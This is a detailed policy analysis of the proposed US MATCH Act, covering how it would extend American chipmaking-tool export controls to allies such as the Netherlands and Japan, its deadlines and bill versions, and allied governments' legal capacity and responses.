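The Senate bill and both House texts set no date for the regulations that extend US controls to allies. The original House bill says only that the agencies "shall issue" them. US controls on allies' exports could therefore start later than day 150, the deadline for allies to match.

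The House bill does put some indirect pressure on the agencies, because they must give Congress a certification about licences on day 180. They could hardly make that certification without having issued the regulations, so they would have about 30 days after the 150-day deadline to finish them, unless they used the waiver.

This pressure is weaker in the committee text, which moves the allies' deadline to day 240 but leaves the first report due on day 180, two months earlier. The next report would be due about ten months after the deadline. A company that wanted faster action against a foreign competitor would also struggle to sue, because of the exemption from the usual court review.

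BIS can move quickly. The 2024 regulation took effect on 2 December, three days before its publication in the Federal Register, and companies had until 31 December to comply with most of its provisions on tools. BIS could draft the new regulations during the talks and issue them as soon as the deadline passed.

### An example: a Dutch machine with an American light source

Suppose ASML wants to sell an older DUV immersion machine to a SMIC plant that makes 28 nm chips. The machine's light source is made in the United States, which is realistic because ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego. American content accounts for less than 25% of the machine's value.

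The table compares today's rules with those that would apply under the original House bill if the Netherlands missed the deadline and the agencies had issued their regulations.

| Transaction | Today | After a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| ASML sells the machine | Dutch law decides | BIS would refuse a licence, even if the Dutch government approved the sale |
| ASML sends a replacement light source made in the US | SMIC's place on the Entity List means that BIS must approve, and it may do so | BIS would refuse |
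| ASML sends a Dutch circuit board that contains chips | Dutch law decides | US rules would prohibit the export |
| ASML sends a Dutch metal bracket with no American content | Dutch law decides | US authority would be doubtful |
| A Dutch engineer repairs the machine | No American licence needed | BIS would refuse a licence |

The sale would fall under US authority on two grounds. The American light source would put the machine above the zero threshold for US content, and the machine's chips would trigger the presumption about American technology. ASML could replace the light source with one from the Japanese supplier Gigaphoton, but the chips would still trigger the presumption. BIS could also stop Cymer from supplying light sources for machines going to China, in which case ASML might not be able to finish them.

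The effect on spare parts would vary more. The American light source is the easiest part to control because it is already subject to US law. Under the House bill, BIS would have to refuse a license for it even if the Netherlands had met the deadline, because the bill's restrictions on American goods do not depend on what allies do. The committee text also names deep ultraviolet light sources among the parts that agencies must consider for its list of "key chokepoint" equipment.

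US authority might not cover the metal bracket, because it contains no chip and no American material. BIS might still claim authority if the bracket came from a factory whose main machinery was a product of American technology. Otherwise the United States would depend on the Dutch government to stop the shipment.

The biggest legal change would affect repair visits. Even if the engineer carried no parts and had no connection to the United States, the visit would require a licence because the machine's contents would make it an applicable item. The requirement would apply even if SMIC had bought the machine years before the bill became law. It would also cover software updates that ASML sent from the Netherlands and advice it gave by video call.

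### Penalties and enforcement

The committee text refers to the penalties in section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of a $50 million machine could bring a civil fine of up to $100 million.

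BIS can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from trading in items subject to the EAR. This can hurt a foreign company more than a fine. In 2018 BIS cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American technology, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. CSIS expects the United States to enforce the MATCH Act in a similar way, by cutting off access to technology it controls.

A complete cutoff would be difficult to use against ASML because American chipmakers need its EUV machines and its engineers. If the United States stopped ASML from building or repairing the machines, it would seriously damage its own chip industry. BIS would be more likely to fine the company, restrict particular parts or prosecute individuals. US courts can easily reach ASML's American subsidiaries and staff, as well as executives who travel to the United States.

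BIS would have more trouble detecting violations. It could check American suppliers' records of the parts they sold, but it could not search a Dutch company's offices without Dutch help. A missing lithography machine would be much easier to notice than a phone call between two engineers. Small foreign suppliers that buy little from the United States and have no staff there would be the hardest to punish.

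### Could European law forbid ASML to comply?

A company can usually obey both governments by refusing the sale. A Dutch export licence allows ASML to deliver a machine but does not require it to. ASML would face a direct legal conflict only if the European Union or the Netherlands prohibited it from following the American rules.

The EU could use its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, to forbid European companies to comply with the MATCH Act. The statute applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex, which was written for American sanctions, chiefly those on Cuba and Iran, and does not cover US export controls on chipmaking tools. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act, but the European Parliament or the member states could block the addition.

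Even then, ASML might not have to defy the United States. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply with a listed law if refusing would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU. ASML could make a strong case because it depends on American parts. The statute also had little practical effect after the EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it could not risk losing access to the American financial system.

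The Netherlands could pass a blocking law of its own, banning compliance with the US controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Unlike that objection, a blocking law would change ASML's legal obligations, but it would leave the country's most important technology company to choose between Dutch and American penalties.

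The more immediate conflict could be with China. SMIC might sue ASML for failing to deliver a machine or honour a service contract, and the outcome would depend on the contract and which country's law governed it. China also issued supply chain regulations in April 2026 that, according to CSIS, combine its export controls and anti-sanctions provisions in a single framework. China could use them against a foreign toolmaker that stopped serving Chinese plants on American orders.

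## Is the deadline still 150 days?

The deadline is probably still 150 days. The House and Senate bills of April 2026 both give allied governments 150 days, and press reports on the defence-bill negotiations use the same figure. However, the text that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April allows 240 days. Negotiators had not released the final wording when Faisal described the talks on 4 December, so it could still differ.

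### How the versions compare

The table compares the three published texts with Faisal's account of the defence-bill version. The dates again assume the law is enacted on 1 January 2027.

| | House bill (2 April) | Senate bill (13 April) | House committee text (20 April) | Defence-bill version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies' deadline | Day 150 (31 May) | Day 150 (31 May) | Day 240 (29 August) | Day 150 (31 May) |
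| Longest extension | 90 days (to 29 August) | 90 days (to 29 August) | 60 days (to 28 October) | Not reported |
| Licences for sales | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Not reported |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Required, with no clear policy | Required, with no outright ban |
| Test for allies | All must match | Each country judged separately | All must match | Not reported |
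| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | Not reported |

### More time in the House committee text

Under the committee text, allies would have until 29 August 2027, and a waiver could add 60 days. The original House bill would allow the August date only with a full waiver.

The agencies would review tools and plants by day 90 instead of day 60. If they shared the results immediately, allies would have 150 days to act on them, compared with 90 under the original bill. But the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives sets no date for sending those results to Congress. The first list with a firm date is in the day-180 report, due on 30 June, 60 days before the allies' deadline.

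A written report on day 120 would replace the day-90 briefing on the talks. It would have to describe any agreements reached and the steps allied governments had promised, so Congress would learn more than it would from the briefing, but a month later.

The committee text would also bar the Commerce secretary from using the waiver in a way that leaves allied controls weaker in practice than American ones, or that harms US companies' technological lead over allied competitors. Any extension lets weaker allied controls continue for a while, so a strict reading would make the waiver useless. The provision more likely means that the secretary could not use the waiver to accept weaker controls permanently.

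### Softer rules on licences

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft dated 27 March, already contained the original bill's policy of denial. Under the committee text, allies would need only a presumption of denial for exports to covered facilities. The Netherlands would still have to give up judging each application on its merits, but it would not have to refuse every one.

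An ally that missed the deadline would face harsher treatment, because the committee text still orders the Commerce Department to issue controls "prohibiting" exports from that country to covered facilities. An ally that matched US controls in time could therefore approve an occasional sale that US rules would forbid if the seller were in a country that missed the deadline.

The committee text requires a licence for servicing but does not directly say how officials should decide on applications. A later clause requires the agencies to certify in the day-180 report that applications to service tools "are reviewed under the same standard". Those words immediately follow a clause about the presumption of denial, so they could extend that presumption to servicing. They could also mean only that the United States and its allies must apply the same standard as each other. The first reading would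 stop most repair visits to SMIC, while the second would let BIS approve many of them.

Lawmakers had begun to relax the servicing rules before the committee met. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a revision of 16 April eased the pressure on ASML's maintenance contracts in China.

### Fewer tools and companies

The committee text still restricts the most important machines, ASML's DUV immersion tools, but identifies them by export control codes instead of by name. TrendForce News' *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the revised bill as more targeted but still containing a nationwide restriction on these machines.

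The cuts mainly affect other tools. The committee text no longer names the tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and through-silicon vias, and it includes only one lithography entry from code 3B993. Some of the tools may still be covered under codes 3B001 and 3B002, which the text keeps in full. The agencies could also add others after their review, if no country of concern makes a comparable tool in high volume.

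The committee text is stricter about parts. The agencies must consider listing items such as optics, lasers, power generators and electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place). If they leave one out, they must explain why and certify that the US government has no information suggesting that the item qualifies. This would make it harder for an administration to keep Zeiss's optics off the list to avoid a dispute with Germany, though a faulty cross-reference makes it somewhat unclear which items the clause covers.

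The list of Chinese companies is shorter. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain on it, but only to the extent that US rules on particular buyers or uses were already restricting them on 1 January 2026. The text is unclear on whether the restriction must apply to the company or to the individual plant. Chinese toolmakers also remain on the list, whatever they produce.

The revised bill no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, so it would cover their plants only if they made advanced chips or chipmaking tools. It would no longer cover the Hua Hong plant that makes 55 nm chips for household appliances, or the plants of foreign companies whose only connection is a joint venture or research agreement with a listed Chinese firm.

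The committee text is tighter in one respect. The duty to restore lifted controls would also apply if an ally weakened its rules "through licensing administration policies or practices", for example by starting to approve applications while leaving a strict law unchanged.

### The clause on unilateral controls

The committee text's clause on unilateral controls could give an administration a reason not to act against an ally, and it might also affect controls on American companies.

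By day 240 the Commerce secretary must put all American-made covered equipment under countrywide controls. If Japan had not adopted matching controls by then, a company such as Lam Research could argue that the US controls were unilateral and that the act did not yet require them. On that reading, the United States would wait for Japan to move first, although the bill is meant to make Japan move. As with the controls on allies, though, the act gives this duty to the Commerce secretary, whom the clause does not mention.

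Even on its broadest reading, the clause would only remove a duty, and BIS could still impose unilateral controls under its existing powers. The Senate bill has no such clause, and its rule of construction protects those powers.

### How the Senate bill differs

The Senate bill, S. 4281, differs from the House bill in how allies are judged, and that could matter more than the number of days. ChinaTalk describes the difference between the bills as mainly one of tone, which is partly true because both began with the same deadline and the same policy of denial.

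The MATCH Act text published by the U.S. Congress requires US agencies to certify by day 150, for each allied supplier country, either that the country has matched US controls or that diplomacy with it has failed. Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the bill with James Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat.

Suppose that on 31 May 2027 Japan had restricted its tools but not yet its exports to covered facilities, and the talks were going well. The agencies could not say that Japan had matched US controls, or honestly say that diplomacy had failed. They could grant a waiver until 29 August, but the bill does not specify what happens if Japan is still in the same position then. An administration that wanted to avoid imposing controls could keep the talks going. The Senate's 150 days might therefore put less pressure on an ally than the House committee's 240, after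 which US controls follow automatically unless every ally has matched them.

The waiver also appears to work country by country. The agencies must certify that "the government of the allied supplier country" is making progress, so progress in Japan could not be grounds for giving the Netherlands more time, though it could be under the House bill.

The bill encourages "positive incentives" but doesn't provide any. Its opening findings call a diplomatic agreement with such incentives the "best and most sustainable path to alignment". The agencies would only have to outline and assess possible incentives in their day-90 briefing. The bill sets aside no money and promises no trade concessions.

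It also has no expiry date, so its requirements would continue until Congress repealed or amended them.

The Senate bill is more precise about when China can make a tool for itself. Production counts as sufficient only if it could meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would also have to rate the tool at least as highly as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Few Chinese tools are likely to pass, because Chinese toolmakers supplied little of their home market in 2023.

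Foreign-owned plants in China are treated more leniently than under the House bill. What an advanced plant makes can qualify it as a covered facility only if a company from a country of concern owns or operates it. SK Hynix could therefore build a new plant in China without its products making it a covered facility, although the countrywide controls would still restrict the tools it could import. The clause on partnerships with listed Chinese companies remains, and Huawei and Hua Hong are still named.

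One passage looks like a mistake. In the talks, the agencies would ask an ally to control "covered" equipment, but they could certify that the ally had matched US controls only if it controlled all its chipmaking equipment. Read literally, the passage would require the Netherlands to restrict even tools that China makes well and in large numbers.

### From the House committee to the defence bill

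The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, using Baumgartner's 20 April text as its starting point. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists a further Baumgartner amendment, adopted by voice vote, but doesn't describe it. The 20 April text is therefore the best guide to what the committee approved, though some details, possibly including the deadline, may have changed on 22 April.

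The committee voted on 22 bills at the same meeting, and only two drew more opposition than the MATCH Act. Two of the other bills would help BIS with its staff shortage, one by letting it recruit highly qualified experts and the other by increasing the number of export control officers stationed abroad. Congress could pass the MATCH Act without passing either of them.

In June Baumgartner filed an amendment to add the MATCH Act to the House's defence bill. The text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, opens with the same findings as the committee text, which suggests that he was working from that version. However, the House appears to have passed the defence bill on 22 July without the MATCH Act.

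The MATCH Act had better prospects in the Senate. In mid-July, Senate leaders planned to include it in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together for a single vote. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a press report that the senator's office republished, names two other measures in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort to add all three.

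Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had endorsed the three bills, welcomed the plan as a major step (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Beijing objected within days. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China.

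Senate Democrats voted on 14 July against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The Senate had apparently still not passed a version by 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the House had passed with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

On 27 August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the groups asked them to make sure the final defence bill included all three measures.

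They had reason to worry, because a provision in the Senate's bill had been dropped the year before. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia lobbied against the provision, and the final law did not include it.

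In late November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing anger at Nvidia in both parties in Congress. That anger is more about chips than chipmaking tools, but it helps the MATCH Act because the Act is in the same legislative package as the chip measures. The Dutch government and parts of the technology industry were still lobbying against the Act.

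### What the negotiators' version probably contains

*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 27 November that allies would have 150 days under the measure that Congress was negotiating. That report alone is weak evidence that the deadline is still 150 days, because news stories often repeat the figure from a bill's first version. The 150-day figure has circulated since the day the House bill appeared, when FDD Action included it in its endorsement.

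Faisal's article is better evidence because it seems to describe the current text rather than the April bill. It gives the 150-day deadline alongside the rule on servicing that was softened in the negotiations. But it is a secondary account that relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

The Senate's manager's amendment shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban on advanced chip sales from two years to 18 months, and Faisal also gives 18 months for the version now under negotiation. The December package is therefore probably based on the Senate's July package. If the MATCH Act was carried over too, the Senate bill's 150 days would be the natural starting point.

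The servicing rule, by contrast, requires a licence but imposes no outright ban, which is close to the House committee text and looser than the Senate bill. Negotiators may have combined the Senate's deadline with the House committee's approach to servicing, and may have borrowed other House provisions too.

The latest possible date is harder to predict because neither Stan nor Faisal describes the waiver. If the negotiators kept the Senate's 90-day extension, the deadline in the example could move from 31 May to 29 August 2027, or only to 30 July if they kept the House committee's 60 days. The choice between a joint test and a country-by-country test is equally uncertain, and so is the expiry date.

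### The Trump administration's position

The White House reportedly opposes the bill but does not appear to have published a formal position. As of mid-July, the administration had not publicly given its views on any of the three measures, according to the report that Banks's office republished. Chalfant reported in August that the White House opposed all three, but did not give the White House's reasons.

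The administration also backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. That support doesn't show what it thinks of controls on Dutch and Japanese tools, which would affect different companies and could help some American ones. Its objection could be to Congress limiting its freedom to negotiate, to the effect on relations with China, or to something else.

The administration's view will matter even if the bill passes, because officials who answer to the president would draw up the equipment list, run the talks and decide whether to seek a waiver. Under the Senate wording, they would also decide when diplomacy had failed.

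### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The MATCH Act is closer to becoming law than at any time since April. Tim Scott endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, his first sign of support, according to Politico as quoted by Political Wire. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures to the defence bill, according to Faisal.

Faisal also cites a Bloomberg report that the full package could appear that same week. Both chambers would then have to pass the defence bill, and the president would have to sign it unless Congress overrode a veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the greater risk to the MATCH Act is that negotiators remove it before the vote. If the measure has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

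## Could allied governments change their rules in time?

The Netherlands could probably require licences for the remaining chipmaking tools, and refuse to grant them, within 150 days and without a vote in parliament. Stopping Dutch engineers from repairing machines in Chinese plants would be much harder, because EU law gives member states little power over services. Japan seems to be in a similar position. There is too little evidence for a firm answer on South Korea and Germany.

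### Why allies would have to act alone

Allied governments usually take their control lists from international groups. The main one for chipmaking tools is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds an item only if all its members, including Russia, agree. Adding an item can take up to three years even in good conditions, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export control law. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state. An ally that wanted to match US controls within months would have to use its national powers.

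The MATCH Act calls for allied controls on tools, named buyers and services. CSIS found that every ally it surveyed can add tools to its own control list. Their powers over named buyers and services are much narrower and mostly concern weapons of mass destruction.

### The Netherlands

Dutch export controls are based on the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of items that are not on the EU's list, or require a licence for them, "for reasons of public security". The government must notify the European Commission and the other member states, but it doesn't need anyone's consent.

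In the Netherlands, the foreign trade minister can use this power by ministerial regulation. ASML had expected the 2023 controls to need new laws, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, but the minister relied on an existing decree.

**Tools.** To decide which lithography machines need a licence, Dutch officials use a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

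smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ maximum numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. An immersion machine with 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35 scores about 36 nm, which is under the Dutch limit of 45 nm. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 scores about 52 nm and needs no licence. The Dutch rules also limit overlay, so an immersion machine less accurate than 2.40 nm needs no licence either. To match the House bill on immersion machines, the minister would only have to delete the overlay limit.

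The ministry could switch its licensing policy from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without new legislation. CSIS notes that the ministry might never publish the change. An unpublished policy would be quick to adopt but harder for US agencies to verify.

Dutch rules also apply to every destination outside the EU. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls them "country-neutral". The Netherlands could have limited them to certain countries, because the EU regulation allows licence requirements for "all or certain destinations".

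A complete ban would be legally harder to impose on ASML's most accurate immersion machines. Article 9 applies only to items that are not on the EU list, and the EU added these machines in November 2025. The Netherlands would therefore have to refuse applications one at a time, after weighing "all relevant considerations" as the regulation requires. ASML might go to court over a policy of refusing every Chinese application whatever the facts. The presumption of denial in the House committee text would be easier to defend than the original bill's policy of denial.

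Under Article 9, the Dutch minister could restrict much of what is needed to repair chipmaking tools, including spare parts, software updates and a good deal of remote advice. Dutch controls already cover specially designed components, software and technology for listed tools. Under the EU regulation, sending software abroad electronically and describing technology to someone abroad over the phone both count as exports.

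The engineer's own work, however, falls under Article 8, on "technical assistance", which applies only to work connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A member state may extend Article 8 to more items, but not to more uses. The Dutch government told parliament in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* that the minister cannot impose a licence requirement unless the EU regulation provides for it.

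Article 8 also exempts the minimum work needed to install, maintain or repair an item that has an export licence. As a result, a machine that ASML exported under licence has more protection from servicing controls than an older machine that never needed a licence.

The Dutch government could read the weapons test broadly, as the United States did. In October 2022 BIS told Americans that helping China make advanced chips might amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, and so required a licence. The Dutch minister's explanatory note to the 2023 controls also links advanced chips to such weapons. This argument would be weak for a Hua Hong plant making chips for household appliances. A broad reading would also not cover engineers hired locally by ASML's Chinese subsidiaries, because Article 8 applies only to people and companies based in the EU or working from there.

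A wider servicing control would need new legislation, and it isn't clear that the Dutch parliament could pass it alone. A Dutch trade lawyer whom CSIS interviewed lists national legislation as a separate source of authority, but the Dutch government describes export control rules as European. Changing the EU regulation would take far longer than 150 days, since the last full revision began in September 2016 and ended in May 2021.

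The Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet strategische diensten* (2024) gave the Dutch minister a clearer power over electronic transfers of software and technology. The bill was dated 29 August 2024, and the king signed it 104 days later. That count excludes drafting and the Council of State's advice, and the bill was technical and met little opposition. A servicing ban aimed at the Netherlands' largest technology company would probably take longer.

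The EU has no equivalent of the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. To block trade with SMIC as a company, the EU would have to use sanctions, which need the agreement of all member states. The Netherlands can still refuse any licence for a listed tool going to SMIC, because applicants must name the end user.

For other goods, the minister might use Article 9 to require a licence for all dual-use items sent to particular plants, because a control list is only one form a national measure can take under the article. But CSIS knew of no ally that had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese chip firms, so the idea is untested. Goods with no plausible military use would still fall outside the regulation.

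### Japan

Japan can also add tools to its export control list without a new law. In 2023 the government used the 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool. Japanese ministries normally allow at least 30 days for public comment on a draft regulation of this kind.

CSIS says allies generally lack controls that apply to a whole country. Japan came close in July 2019, when it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners and required individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rules did not prevent. The episode suggests that Japan could single out China in its licensing, but also that Tokyo Electron's foreign plants could become a loophole.

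Nothing in the CSIS survey suggests that Japan would need legislation to refuse more licences.

Japan's powers over buyers and services are weaker. Its end-user list contains only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. That might let Japan add a Chinese chipmaker with proven military customers, but hardly every plant the House bill covers. Japan restricts services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction, so it would need either a much broader reading of that rule or a new law to stop Tokyo Electron's repair work.

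### South Korea

South Korea can control tools outside the international lists and can restrict some end users, though less freely than the United States can. Its export controls on services are as narrow as Japan's.

South Korea has another law that might help, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The government has often used it to stop firms from transferring technology to mainland China, even when there was no link to weapons. The law protects South Korea's industrial advantage, so it could plausibly apply to an engineer who shares trade secrets. It is a less natural fit for routine repairs to a machine that a Chinese plant already owns.

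South Korea was not part of the 2023 understanding, so it has no comparable first-round rule whose timing could be measured. It is also uncertain who would have to approve a new control and how much notice companies would get.

### Germany

Germany has the same Article 9 power as the Netherlands and faces the same EU limits on servicing and named buyers. It already has some of the controls, because every member state must require licences for the tools added to the EU list in November 2025.

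Germany has a faster route for other items. Under Article 10, if the Netherlands puts an item on its published national list, German officials can require a licence to export it by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security. A specialised part such as a Zeiss lens may have only one exporter. US agencies would then have to decide whether a letter to that company had the same practical effect as a general control.

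Most of this would concern spare parts sent directly to China. Optics that Zeiss sends to ASML in the Netherlands stay inside the EU, so they are not exports. The Dutch government decides whether the finished machine may leave the EU. It is harder to judge how quickly Germany could issue its own general rule, because Germany also took no part in the first round.

### How long the first round took

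The best test of the deadline is how long the Netherlands and Japan took the last time they followed a major US rule on chipmaking tools. The Dutch dates below come from the minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) and the official gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). CSIS gives only the month for Japan.

| Date | Step | Days after the US rule |
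|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States issues its controls | 0 |
| Late January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding | About 110 |
| 8 March 2023 | The Dutch minister announces controls to parliament | 152 |
| 23 June 2023 | The minister signs the regulation | 259 |
| 30 June 2023 | The gazette publishes it | 266 |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect | 267 to 297 |
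| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch controls take effect | 329 |

A 150-day deadline counted from the US rule would have expired on 6 March 2023, two days before the Dutch minister announced anything. A 240-day deadline would have expired on 4 June, before either the Dutch or the Japanese controls were in force. A further 60 days, the extension in the House committee text, would have been enough for Japan but not for the Netherlands.

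Counting from the January understanding gives shorter times, but both still exceed 150 days. Japan took at least 151 days and the Netherlands about 215. This may be the fairer comparison for a government that has already decided to cooperate. However, the United States had consulted both countries before October 2022, so the issue was not new to either government.

Little of the Dutch delay was legally required. The government took 152 days to reach a public decision, 107 days to turn it into a signed regulation, and a week to publish it. The remaining 63 days were notice to companies, in line with the normal Dutch policy of publishing a regulation at least two months before it takes effect.

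Advance notice of controls also gives buyers time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### The later Dutch expansions

The Netherlands has moved faster since then. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. The minister signed the regulation on 2 September 2024, and it took effect on 7 September, one day after publication. According to the explanatory note, the quick start was meant to spare the industry significant disadvantages.

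The next expansion, the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), covered more deposition tools, cleaning and inspection tools, and some lithography software. The Staatscourant published it on 15 January 2025, 44 days after the US rule of December 2024, and it took effect on 1 April, 120 days after the US rule. This is the best evidence that a 150-day deadline is feasible for tools, but it is not conclusive. The Dutch note attributes the changes to new technical knowledge and does not mention the US rule, and officials may have started work well before December.

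The EU as a whole was slower. It adopted part of the Dutch list in September 2025, and the change took effect on 15 November, more than two years after the first Dutch controls. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) kept the rest of the list under national controls, including the less accurate immersion machines.

### What these rules left out

Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan had three gaps. It did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. It did not restrict named companies, and it had no controls aimed at China's production of its own chipmaking tools.

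The bill would require allies to close all three gaps. The later Dutch expansions only added to the list of tools, software and technology that need a licence, so they closed none of the gaps directly. The Netherlands has more than three years of experience extending that list, but almost none with the other controls the bill would require.

### Could they do it in 150 or 240 days?

The 2023 timings can be used to roughly forecast how long a new Dutch regulation on chipmaking tools would take. That year, the government drafted, signed and published the regulation within 114 days of announcing it. The table adds the notice given before the rules took effect, which was 63 days in 2023 or one day in 2024.

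| When the Dutch start drafting | Done with two months' notice | Done with one day's notice |
|---|---|---|
| At enactment | Day 177 | Day 115 |
| Day 60, when the House bill's equipment list is due | Day 237 | Day 175 |
| Day 90, when the House committee text's review is due | Day 267 | Day 205 |

At that pace, the Netherlands would meet a 150-day deadline only if it began at once, worked from the tools named in the bill, and gave almost no notice. It would meet a 240-day deadline in most cases. It could well draft the rules faster this time because it would be amending an existing list.

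The number of licence applications should be manageable. The ministry expected the 2023 controls to produce 24 at first and 20 a year after that. But requiring a licence for every product sent to SMIC that contains a chip would produce far more.

The other parts of the bill's test depend less on speed than on legal power:

| What the bill asks | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
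| License more tools | By regulation; possible in 150 days, likely in 240 | By regulation; 150 days would be tight | Has the power; timing unknown | Has the power; timing unknown |
| Refuse licences for China | By changing policy, with some legal risk | Probably by changing policy | Unclear | Probably by changing policy, with the same legal risk |
| Stop repair work | Parts and software by regulation; labour probably needs new law | Probably needs new law | Unclear | Same limits as the Netherlands |
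| Block other goods to covered facilities | Partly, through an untested use of Article 9 | Probably needs wider powers | Probably needs wider powers | Same limits as the Netherlands |

In the Netherlands, the main obstacle to changing the rules on tools and licences is political will. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Even a willing minister would lack clear authority over repair work and named buyers.

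A cooperative Dutch government would therefore probably still fall short of the full test after 240 days. Its best chance of passing would be the clause that accepts other controls with "the same practical effect". The government could cut off spare parts, software and technical advice, and argue that an engineer without them could not keep a machine running for long. US agencies would have to decide whether that was enough.

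## How have allied governments responded?

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act and is trying to persuade Congress to remove it from the defence bill. The European Commission and at least five other EU countries support the Dutch. Japan and South Korea could face the same deadline, but their governments' views on the act are much less clear.

### The first Dutch objections

On 10 April, Hoogeveen, a member of the Dutch parliament for the right-wing party JA21, sent the government written questions about the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, replied on 12 May that the government opposed the bill's reach over exports from other countries, because each country is responsible for its own export control laws (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

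By then the Dutch government had raised its objections with the US administration and members of Congress. The prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma had done so in person during the king and queen's visit to the United States.

The written answers were cautious. Sjoerdsma said members of Congress had to form their own view of the bill, and that it might still change or fail. He also said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He described Dutch controls as "surgical", meaning that they address particular national security risks.

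Sjoerdsma warned that broad restrictions could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. He repeated the warning in a second set of answers on 15 June (Sjoerdsma, 2026). Members of parliament had also asked how likely a servicing ban was to lead to breach-of-contract claims against ASML, but he gave no estimate.

Both sets of answers describe a bill that would presume denial of licences for sales and servicing. For sales, this matches the House committee text but not the original House and Senate bills, which have a stricter policy of denial. The committee text is ambiguous on servicing, but the Dutch government evidently reads it strictly. Under that reading, most repair visits to a company such as SMIC would stop.

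Later in June, Sjoerdsma went to Washington, where he met members of Congress and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). He called it "exceptional" that he had come to outline Dutch concerns to Congress, according to Digital Pakistan. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes him as mainly irritated after the talks. This was the second visit to Washington by Dutch ministers in a short period to discuss the bill.

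### The campaign against the defence-bill route

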